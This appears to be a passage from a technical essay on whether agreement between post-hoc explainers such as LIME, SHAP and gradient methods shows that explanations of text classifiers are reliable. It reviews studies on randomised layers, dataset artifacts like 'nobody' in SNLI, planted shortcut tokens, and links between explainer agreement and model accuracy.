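| Explainer | Overlap with the second trained classifier | Overlap with the untrained layers |
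|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

A Jaccard index of 0.69 means that the plain gradient kept about 82% of its top tokens when random numbers replaced the layers that make the decision. For one headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, it chose the same eight tokens for the original and randomised classifiers, including "down", "shares" and "nokia", but also a comma and a full stop.

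These figures don't show that the gradient explainers ignored the model. An explainer that highlighted the same words for the trained and untrained versions of a classifier may have described both correctly, because the untrained versions kept their encoders, which evidently still held useful information about the task. On SST-2, which has two classes of nearly equal size, a classifier with no information would be right about half the time. Three of the four untrained classifiers were right only 21% to 30% of the time, so they were separating positive from negative sentences but mostly attaching the wrong label. The fourth was right 80% of the time.

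The test still matters for the overlap check, because if three gradient explainers each keep most of their top tokens without the trained decision layers, the overlap between them may mainly reflect which words stand out in the encoder. Kernel SHAP was much more sensitive to the change. Its top tokens with trained and untrained layers had an overlap of 0.45 or lower in 15 of the 16 combinations. Part of this difference may be due to signs, because the gradient scores in the study were lengths, which are never negative, while SHAP scores can be negative.

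A user could measure a baseline for the overlap by running the explainers on a fully randomised copy of the model, encoder included. The copy has learned nothing, so any overlap on it comes from the text, the architecture or the explainers. This baseline is more realistic than the k²/n formula. Overlap above this baseline still doesn't show that the explainers are correct, because an explainer can respond to a model's weights and describe the model badly.

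### Tokens that contributed nothing

An odd-looking top token doesn't prove that an explainer is wrong, because the model may rely on that token, so a stricter test needs a model whose unused tokens are known. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, avoided this problem with a two-part network that rates beers from written reviews. The first part selects some of the words, and the second predicts the rating from only those words.

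This design doesn't guarantee that the other words are irrelevant, because the first part's selection could depend on them. For example, it might select "very" only when "good" comes next, so that selecting "very" also conveys that "good" is there. The team therefore ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept only the reviews for which the selection stayed the same. In those reviews, the unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction. The team also required each review to have at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

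They tested LIME, SHAP and L2X on ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. L2X learns to pick a small set of informative words.

| Explainer | Top token contributed nothing | A token that contributed nothing outranked a clearly relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3–15% of reviews | 14–32% |
| SHAP | 3–5% | 9–17% |
| L2X | 7–13% | 29–32% |

All three explainers did far better than chance. About nine in ten words in the aroma reviews contributed nothing, so an explainer that picked its top word at random would have been wrong about 90% of the time.

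In one review that the network rated for palate, LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first and second. Neither word contributed to the prediction, and the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous". An overlap check with k = 2 would therefore have shown perfect agreement on two wrong tokens. L2X also had both words among its top tokens, so adding it as a third explainer would not have exposed the mistake. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which includes a later version of the test, also reports that LIME gave "gorgeous" almost no weight.

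A person would probably have accepted the wrong answer too, because the tokens the explainers shared were plausible, though not faithful to the model. "Mouthfeel" is the kind of word that should affect a palate rating, while "gorgeous" sounds like a comment on the beer's appearance.

One example doesn't show how common such joint mistakes are, and the published error rates are for each explainer separately. For aroma, LIME's top token contributed nothing in 14.8% of reviews and SHAP's in 4.2%. If these errors were independent, both top tokens would be wrong in only 0.6% of reviews, and they would seldom be the same token. If LIME were also wrong whenever SHAP was, the figure would be 4.2%. The usefulness of agreement depends on where the true rate lies between the two.

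Camburu and colleagues also point out that LIME and SHAP measure something slightly different from what their test checks. The test checks which words the model used for a particular review, whereas LIME and SHAP average a word's effect over many altered versions of that review. Suppose a model gives a text 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review that contains both "very good" and "nice", the model returns 0.9 because of "very good" and never uses "nice". Yet "nice" gets a Shapley value of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for "good" and 0.12 for "very".

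"Nice" scores well because it would have raised the output if the other words were missing. Something similar may have happened with "mouthfeel", which the network might have selected in copies without "gorgeous". If so, LIME and SHAP were right by their own definitions. The user would still be wrong to conclude that "mouthfeel" drove this prediction, and the explainers' agreement would make that mistake more convincing.

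### One top feature for 27 models

An explainer may also give the same answer for models that work differently. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict the quality of red wines from 11 chemical measurements and kept the 27 that were almost as accurate as the best one. They used LIME and SHAP to explain each model's predictions for 50 wines. LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models in almost every comparison, while SHAP's top feature differed in 12% of comparisons between models.

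One explanation is that a single measurement really dominates. The 27 models came from only two families, both built from decision trees, so they may have learned much the same thing. The other is that LIME's simple linear fit hides real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open, but their other results give little reason to think LIME was the worse explainer. When they changed one feature at a time, LIME's rankings matched the resulting changes in the predictions slightly better than SHAP's, with average correlations of 0.31 for LIME and 0.29 for SHAP.

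Identical explanations are unusual even for models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made more than 93,000 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that models with matching predictions can have quite different attributions, mainly because the models are of different types. So an explainer that returns the same feature for every model should be checked for whether it responds to the differences between them. If it doesn't, its agreement with SHAP on one of those models is weak evidence for SHAP's result.

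### Explainers from different families

Comparing explainers that work in different ways is the natural defence of the overlap check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that gradient and perturbation explainers tend to fail for different reasons. A saturated gradient doesn't affect occlusion, which can instead fail when the model reacts strangely to placeholders, a problem the plain gradient doesn't have.

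Zafar and colleagues' results support this defence because replacing the decision layers changed most of Kernel SHAP's top tokens but few of the plain gradient's. If the plain gradient highlights a word only because it stands out in the encoder, Kernel SHAP will often leave it out. A token that both Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient select is therefore better evidence than one shared by the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

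But an explainer's family is an imperfect guide to which errors it shares with others. Integrated Gradients can have the same problem with a bad baseline as the perturbation explainers, as the placeholder example shows. Its path also runs through embeddings between the baseline and real words, which correspond to no word. Preferences for certain kinds of word don't follow the families either, since the plain gradient's preferences are closer to LIME's than to Gradient × Input's.

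A cross-family pair probably falls somewhere in the middle of the copying table. Even if the second explainer copies only 10% of the time, the chance that a shared token is wrong rises from 13% to 21%. Estimating the real figure for a pair requires texts whose important tokens are known and a count of how often both explainers make the same mistake.

Explainers from every family can make the same error because they all score only the tokens that are present, while a model can also respond to what is missing. For example, a classifier might call a short review positive mainly because it contains no criticism. The explainers can't highlight a missing complaint, so they will divide the importance among the words in the review, and they may well agree on which word ranks highest.

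## What if the shared tokens are dataset artifacts?

Explainers can also agree because they all describe the model correctly, even when the token they share is bad evidence for the label. Some tokens predict the label only because of how people collected the data. If a model relies on such a token, every faithful explainer should highlight it. The overlap check then correctly identifies what drove the prediction, but it will mislead a user who takes agreement as a sign that the model relied on good evidence.

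### Artifacts and shortcuts

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artifact. *UNMASK* (2026) notes that a trained model may use only some of the artifacts in its data, so not every artifact leads to a shortcut.

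SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, shows how artifacts arise. Crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it (the hypotheses). One had to be true given the caption (entailment), one might be true (neutral) and one could not be true (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports signs that workers used the same few tricks to write quickly. Many contradicted a caption by describing someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity.

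The instructions probably contributed. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model such habits as selective rejection. Suppose a word is equally common with two labels in ordinary language, but writers discard a fraction r of the sentences that pair it with the second label. They keep every sentence with the first label, so its share of the word's occurrences becomes

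$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If writers discard half of the unwanted sentences, the share of wanted sentences rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce this imbalance, but makes it easier to detect.

Models learn these imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it with the 50 with the weakest. On average, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the strongly linked words. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the results may not show how the model treats the same words in a full sentence.

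### Why overlap can't identify an artifact

An explainer's ranking depends on the model and the text, and the overlap depends only on the rankings, so neither depends on the task. For example, some IMDb reviews include a rating such as "4/10", and classifiers learn to use it. The rating is excellent evidence for a company that wants to know what reviewers thought of a film, but it is an artifact for researchers who want a model to infer opinions from prose. The explainers would return the same tokens, with the same overlap, in both cases.

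Researchers also disagree about what counts as an artifact. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They think even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review on its own, since the writer may be negating it or being sarcastic. Under Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition, "amazing" is probably not an artifact, because it would presumably still correlate with praise in an ideal sample of reviews. So "superb", the one token all three explainers shared in the film review, is an artifact by the first definition but sound evidence by the second. Gardner and colleagues accept that such words are useful to someone who only wants accurate labels.

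### The word "nobody"

Suppose a dataset for the same task has three equally common labels, and "nobody" occurs in 200 training hypotheses, 180 of them contradictions. Given the premise "A man is reading on a bench" and the hypothesis "Nobody is on the bench", a classifier trained on this data correctly predicts a contradiction. LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all rank "nobody" first.

Explainers could rank "nobody" first even if the model answered "contradiction" whenever it saw that word. A model that properly compared the two sentences would give the same prediction. The result looks sensible because "nobody" makes the sentences conflict, so a model comparing them would need it.

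**Corpus statistics** show whether the word predicts the label in the data. Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic, which measures how far the observed share lies from the base rate, in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667/200}} \approx 17$$

For the 28,000 different words in SNLI, their strict threshold corresponds to a z of about 5, so a z of 17 is far beyond chance. The real dataset has a similar imbalance. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) found "Nobody" in 592 hypotheses in the part of SNLI they used, and 93% of those hypotheses were contradictions, which gives a z of about 31.

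A high z doesn't always mean a strong association. A word that occurs 10,000 times would pass the threshold even if only 36% of the hypotheses containing it had the same label. The statistic also can't show whether a particular model uses the word, since it is calculated without a model.

Word swaps test the model itself, but the user has to choose swaps where sound reasoning and the shortcut would give different answers.

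| Edit | Sound model | Model that relies on "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| Change the hypothesis to "Somebody is on the bench" | entailment | probably not contradiction |
| Change the hypothesis to "No one is on the bench" | contradiction | depends on what else it learned |
| Change the premise to "The bench is empty" | entailment | contradiction |

The first edit reveals little because both models should change their answer. The second preserves the meaning, but "no" is also strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, so a model that had learned both shortcuts would keep its answer and appear sound. Rephrasing the hypothesis as "The bench is empty" has the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that 93% of the hypotheses it counted with "empty" were contradictions. Changing the premise is the clearest test,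 since it reverses the correct answer without touching "nobody".

**A test set with the correlation broken** shows how much the shortcut matters overall. Suppose a user writes 300 new pairs with "nobody" in the hypothesis, 100 for each label. If the model follows the shortcut on a fraction s of the pairs, and is right 90% of the time when it compares the sentences properly, its expected accuracy is

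$$\frac{s}{3} + 0.9\,(1-s)$$

At s = 0.6, this is 56%. On ordinary test data, where 90% of the "nobody" pairs are contradictions, the same model would score 90% whatever the value of s. So neither ordinary accuracy nor the overlap between explainers reveals the problem.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

Researchers discovered the scale of the problem by removing the premise from every example, a test that two teams published in 2018. Without the premise, a model can't judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

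Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35%.

Poliak and colleagues trained a recurrent network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69%. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, beating the best published result for models that saw both sentences.

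Some clues were single words, such as "nobody," which Poliak and colleagues counted 52 times, always in a contradiction. Others were less visible. In a dataset built by swapping words for paraphrases, the model seemed to use grammar, because sentences labeled "not entailed" were more often ungrammatical. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

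These results show that the datasets contain artifacts, but not that models with access to both sentences use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText got right without the premise ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. Some of the gap may instead come from ambiguous examples and labelling errors, which could be more common among the hard pairs. Scores around 70% are also far above chance, so the models must have learned something besides the artifacts.

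Generating the data with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses using the original SNLI instructions. A BERT classifier given only these hypotheses labeled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. These models are old, but people who generate training data with newer ones can run the same test.

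Part of the evidence on how much explainers agree also comes from SNLI and MNLI, so some of the shared tokens in those studies may have been artifacts.

### Planted shortcuts

Shortcuts are also useful for testing explainers, because a researcher who plants one knows which token should rank first. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens to SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. In the simplest version, one token always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger.

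The team then checked that the models used the planted tokens. On test texts whose labels depended only on these tokens, models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. This is much stronger evidence about what drove a prediction than researchers usually have.

The table shows how often each explainer ranked the planted token first. LIME used 3,000 damaged copies per text, and Integrated Gradients started from an all-zero baseline.

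| Explainer | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: IMDb | BERT: toxicity | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: IMDb | LSTM: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These figures set bounds on how often the explainers' top tokens overlap. For BERT on SST-2, the plain gradient and LIME both ranked the planted token first in at least 97% of texts. A user relying on an overlap check with k = 1 would trust that token, even though it is a pure artifact. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input agreed in at most 30% of texts, so the check would flag most of these explanations as unreliable, even though the plain gradient was nearly always right.

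Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients had identical scores on BERT, and Bastings and colleagues concluded that the extra steps of Integrated Gradients made no difference with this baseline. So the two explainers probably chose the same token in most texts, including many of the 71% where they missed the planted token. In those texts, a user who ran only these two would see them agree on the wrong token.

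Settings mattered as much as the choice of explainer. Averaging the gradient's components, instead of taking its length, cut the plain gradient's success on SST-2 from 0.99 to about 0.42. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the result for Integrated Gradients from 0.29 to 0.71.

Real shortcuts often involve several tokens. For example, "3 out of 10" makes a review negative, but "3" alone doesn't. Bastings and colleagues also planted pairs of tokens that determined the label only together, or only in a certain order. On BERT, the plain gradient still put 87% to 100% of the planted tokens in its top two, compared with 59% to 88% for LIME. For shortcuts like these, explainers may agree on one token and miss the other, and even perfect agreement on both wouldn't reveal the rule that connects them.

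The planted tokens were new to the models and predicted the label perfectly, while most real artifacts are ordinary words with weaker correlations. Each result also comes from a single trained model. The ranking of explainers may therefore not hold for natural artifacts.

### How a shortcut works inside a model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic artifact. They edited IMDb reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training set but strongly affected the model. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the "negative" actor's name. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor's name was used instead.

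To find the mechanism, the team ran the model on a review with the negative actor's name, then on the same review with a neutral name instead. They copied parts of the second run's internal calculations into the first and measured how the output changed. This led them to a few attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer. These heads, late in the network, gave extra weight to the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label, using information that earlier layers had added at the name's position before the model had processed the rest of the review.

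Switching the heads off removed most of the effect. Accuracy on positive reviews with the negative actor's name rose from 63% to 81%, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one percentage point. So an explainer that highlighted the name would have been faithful to the model.

Eshuijs and colleagues used the finding to build an explainer that scores tokens by what these heads take from them. Both this explainer and LIME separated shortcut names from neutral names better than Integrated Gradients did. A user who compared LIME with Integrated Gradients might therefore see low overlap in the very cases where LIME had found the shortcut.

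The new explainer didn't distinguish artifacts from good evidence. On unedited reviews, it highlighted both "good" and the rating "4/10". Words and ratings can both affect the output through attention heads, and whether a rating is legitimate evidence depends on what the user wants the model to do.

### Sensible words can hide an artifact

Explainers can also agree on a reasonable word while the model relies on an artifact they don't show. This can happen when the artifact isn't a token. The length of an SNLI hypothesis and the grammar of a paraphrase are clues to the label, but an explainer can only divide their effect among the words in the text. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) separates shortcuts based on whether a term occurs from those based on style or concepts, and token scores work well only for the first kind.

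Models trained on MNLI tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Given "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall", such a model may wrongly predict entailment. Explainers might all highlight "banker" and "tall", which are reasonable words to highlight, but the scores wouldn't show that the model was responding to the repetition.

An artifact can also be spread over so many tokens that none of them reaches the top-k set. Suppose a medical classifier's "cancer" score for an abstract gets 0.20 from the word "tumour" and 0.10 from "biopsy". Another 0.30 comes from six function words, at 0.05 each, that reflect the house style of a journal that publishes mostly cancer research. Every explainer ranks "tumour" and "biopsy" first, so overlap at k = 2 is perfect, even though half of the score comes from the journal's style.

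Finally, the artifact may be absent from the texts that the user inspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then used images without the cue to compare explanations from a model that relied on it with explanations from a normal model.

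For hand X-rays and the hospital tag, the similarity between the two models' explanations (1 means identical) was 0.35 to 0.39 for three explainers, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. It was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, whose explanations had hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. By the team's own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so most of the explanations did change. The team still concluded that the explanations wouldn't alert a user to an unknown cue. A user normally has no clean model for comparison, and can't see the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. Blur was hard to detect even in images that contained it.

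### Is an odd shared token a useful lead?

A defender of the overlap check could reply that agreement on a strange token is valuable because it helps the user find an artifact. LIME did this when it highlighted "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup classifier. Results with planted shortcuts also support the argument, since the plain gradient and LIME nearly always found the single planted token in BERT.

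However, people often fail to act on such leads. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds so well that it scored 97% on pictures without animals, and the explanations highlighted those backgrounds. In a study of dog-breed classifiers, the team asked 54 people to rate whether they would recommend a model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

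With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, participants gave a median rating of 2 to a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 to the normal model. With Integrated Gradients, both models received a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the explanations for the background model highlighted something unexpected, but they didn't firmly reject the model.

Half of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were warned about possible spurious cues. With or without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. Participants rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they had both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts instead of individual pixels. Both studies report ratings for one explanation method at a time, so they don't show whether agreement between several would have been more persuasive.

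Explainers can also highlight an artifact that the model ignores. When Adebayo and colleagues gave a normal model images with the hospital tag, all four explainers still highlighted the tag to some extent. On dog pictures, the plain gradient's explanation matched the tag's location slightly better for a model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71).

Even so, a lead doesn't have to be right very often to be worth following. Suppose 5% of predictions depend on an odd token. Explainers agree on an odd token in 90% of those cases and in 10% of all other cases. The probability that the shared token really is a shortcut is then

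$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

About one lead in three would be genuine, which is too few to justify trusting the token but enough to justify masking it in a few hundred texts. But the approach can only find artifacts that look odd, and a user would probably accept "nobody" or "sleeping" without checking further.

A method from Pezeshkpour and colleagues can make these leads more informative. It finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the tokens responsible for that influence. For the bench example, it might return contradictions about different scenes, all with "nobody" highlighted. The user could then see the pattern without suspecting the word in advance.

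The team tested the idea on IMDb reviews that contained a numerical rating. Replacing the rating with a misleading one changed the prediction for 38% of the reviews, so the model used the rating. A number appeared among the top five tokens for 64% of the reviews with the plain gradient and 78% with Integrated Gradients. With combined methods, the share ranged from 48% to 99% depending on the pairing, so only some pairings improved on the single methods.

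The combined methods also exposed the repetition shortcut in sentence pairs, because they highlight words in training examples, where not every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. The top word appeared in both sentences in 38% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a random choice. Nine graduate students also tried to identify artifacts that the team had planted in film reviews. Their average accuracy was 4% when they saw only the influential training examples, 32% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with a combined method.

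The same team also looked for tokens that recurred across many misclassified texts, instead of relying on one explanation. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the recurring tokens included "you", "the", "@" and several punctuation marks. The researchers then masked each token to see whether the model used it. Masking "the" changed 12.7% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while masking a random token changed 1.8%.

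## Does low overlap pick out unreliable explanations?

Low overlap is a useful warning if it occurs for most unreliable explanations and few reliable ones. It can fail in both respects, because sound explainers can disagree and mistaken ones can agree. Its usefulness depends on how often each happens, which hardly anyone has measured. The closest evidence comes from studies of related questions, and two of these suggest opposite answers.

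### Is the odd one out usually wrong?

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested whether an explainer that disagrees with all the others is likely to be unreliable. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on artificial texts of about 20 tokens, such as random sequences of commas and full stops, and assigned the labels at random. The models had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing. No position or type of token should have ranked first more often than any other, so an explainer that kept ranking the first token highest was probably biased.

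The team ran six explainers on three such datasets, with ten trained copies of each model. For each explainer, they recorded the position and type of its top token across the test texts. They measured bias as how far these choices were from an even spread, and also measured how far the choices were, on average, from those of the other explainers.

Two models and three datasets give six comparisons. In all six, the explainer furthest from the others also had the strongest position bias, and in four it had the strongest bias for type of token. Picking an explainer at random would find the most biased one only one time in six. But the six position results aren't independent, because the plain gradient was the outlier in five of them. They mostly show that comparing explainers exposed the plain gradient's strong bias towards certain positions. Two standard erasure tests did not detect this bias,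 and gave every explainer a score close to zero.

Closeness to the other explainers was a much poorer guide. In the comma and full-stop texts, LIME had the lowest position bias of the six explainers on ModernBERT (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet it was the second furthest from the rest. A user who distrusted outliers would therefore have been wary of the least biased explainer. Being an outlier is a good reason for suspicion only if most of the other explainers are sound. If most of them share a bias, an unbiased explainer will differ from them.

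A second experiment used real language. The same two models learned to detect almost perfectly whether a text describes cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six possible orders. An explainer that follows the strongest clue regardless of its position should choose a token from the first, middle and last sentence equally often.

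On the causal texts, the outlier was again the most biased explainer for both models. This time it was Integrated Gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, so there is no single explainer to avoid. The pattern also held for BERT on the non-causal texts, but ModernBERT's biases on those texts were too small to show a pattern.

Some of this bias may come from the models rather than the explainers. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, and if BERT does rely more on late information, an explainer that shows this is faithful. The experiments also compare explainers over whole test sets, which can help a user decide which explainer to drop, but the overlap check has to identify which individual explanations to doubt.

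### Five medical abstracts

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues claim more directly that agreement between explainers signals reliability. They used DeBERTa-v3, a transformer not trained on their categories, to sort 5,000 medical abstracts by how well each one matched written descriptions of five disease groups. They then compared the top 20 tokens from five explainers. Recall is the share of a category's abstracts that the model labelled correctly.

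| Category | Recall | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 85.7% | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| General pathological | 6.0% | 0.17 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, and the team concludes that agreement rises with predictive performance. Much of that correlation comes from the general category. Without it, the correlation is 0.72 across four points, which could easily arise by chance.

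A bigger problem is that each recall figure is based on 1,000 abstracts, while each Jaccard figure is based on only one. The team chose one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. The general abstract, about jaw pain caused by muscle strain, had the lowest overlap in the study, yet it was among the roughly 60 in its category that the model got right. The team acknowledges the small sample and calls for a larger one.

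They also examined five general abstracts that the model got wrong, but only with SHAP, so the study has no overlap figure for any wrong prediction. In four of the five, SHAP showed a clear cause. For example, the word "biopsy" pushed a paper on the safety of outpatient lung biopsies into the tumour category. Other explainers might well have highlighted "biopsy" too, and the wrong prediction would then have passed the overlap check. Only one of the five explanations scattered its scores over uninformative words such as "it".

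Two of the reported Jaccard values also raise a question about the method, because two sets of 20 different tokens cannot produce them. Such sets have a Jaccard index of s/(40 − s), where s is the number of tokens they share. The reported value for SHAP and LIME on the cardiovascular abstract is 0.529, but sharing 13 tokens gives 0.481 and sharing 14 gives 0.538. The lowest reported value is 0.036, but sharing one token gives 0.026 and sharing two gives 0.053.

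Smaller token sets explain these overlap values, since 0.529 is 9/17 and 0.036 is 1/28. For the general abstract, one combination of sizes fits all ten values: 7 tokens for SHAP, 18 for LIME, 11 for occlusion, 20 for Gradient × Input and 12 for Attention × Gradient. The team most likely merged repeated words after selecting the top 20, though the paper doesn't mention this.

The index has a lower maximum when the sets differ in size. A set of 7 and a set of 18 can't score above 7/18, or 0.39, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Averaged over the ten pairs, the highest possible score is 0.62 for the general abstract and 0.72 for the tumour abstract (whose sets must have had 9 to 17 tokens). The difference between these maximums accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.17 and 0.33.

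Agreement on a token does not show that the token is good evidence for the topic. All five explainers picked "flap" in the nervous-system abstract, which describes how children learn to control the muscles of the mouth and throat after surgery to correct their speech. The model may have responded to this word, but a surgical flap is poor evidence that a text concerns the nervous system, and the tumour abstract also describes one.

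### Easy texts with low agreement

Jukić and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in 2022, using far more texts. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on four classification tasks. After each of five passes through the training data, they checked which texts each model classified correctly. They then compared explainers on texts the model got right every time, two or three times, or never.

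| Dataset | Always right | Right two or three times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Agreement, measured as the average correlation between pairs of explainers, was highest on texts where the model's predictions varied. On three of the four datasets, it was lower for texts the model always got right than for texts it never got right. On those three, flagging texts with low agreement would therefore pick out the model's easiest texts more often than its consistent mistakes.

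The team suggests that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for its label, so a small change to any one token hardly affects the output. The gradients are then small and give an explainer little information. In support, the team found that more confident predictions tended to have smaller gradients, with a correlation of −0.39.

Their regularisation experiment suggests that small gradients can't be the whole reason for the lower agreement on easy texts. They retrained the models with a penalty, called tying, that keeps each token's internal representation close to its original embedding. The link between confidence and gradient size disappeared, but the gap in agreement remained. Averaged over the four datasets, the gap between easy texts and those where the model wavered was 0.14 before the change and 0.13 after it.

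Tying also raised DistilBERT's overall agreement from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60, while its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) changed by at most 0.02. A threshold of 0.45 would flag the average text under the original model and pass it under the retrained one, so anyone using an overlap threshold would need to set it separately for each model. Without known correct explanations, the team couldn't tell whether the retrained model's explanations were more faithful.

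Several differences could reconcile the two studies. One is that the medical study compares categories, while Jukić and colleagues compare texts within a task, so both patterns could hold. Explainers may agree more on a category with a distinctive vocabulary than on other categories, even if they agree less on its easiest texts, which use the most of that vocabulary.

The choice of agreement measure could also matter. Suppose an abstract contains "tumour", "carcinoma", "metastatic" and "malignant". Explainers may divide the importance among these words very differently, yet all four could still appear in every explainer's top 20. Pearson's r, which Jukić and colleagues used, would be low in that case, but high if every explainer singled out the same token.

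The two studies also used different explainers. Jukić and colleagues used four that all send signals backwards through the network, and left out LIME because it takes a lot of computation. The medical study included three perturbation explainers. The simplest possibility, though, is that five abstracts are too few to show any trend. Running the medical comparison on a few hundred abstracts per category, including misclassified ones, would show whether the two studies really conflict.

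### Three meanings of "unreliable"

Part of the confusion is that people want low overlap to detect three different problems: a wrong prediction, an explanation that is unfaithful to the model, and a prediction that another equally accurate model might reach for different reasons. Low overlap can be good at detecting one of these and useless for the others.

A wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation, and "biopsy" was probably one. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) compared classifiers' accuracy with the correctness of their explanations, using strings of symbols generated by known rules. Across datasets, the correlation was 0.62 for SHAP's explanations and 0.46 for LIME's. But "correct" here meant matching the rule that generated the labels. If a classifier had learned the wrong rule, a faithful explanation of it would count as incorrect,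 so some correlation was to be expected. These correlations also describe average performance, so a user can't rely on them to decide which individual predictions to doubt.

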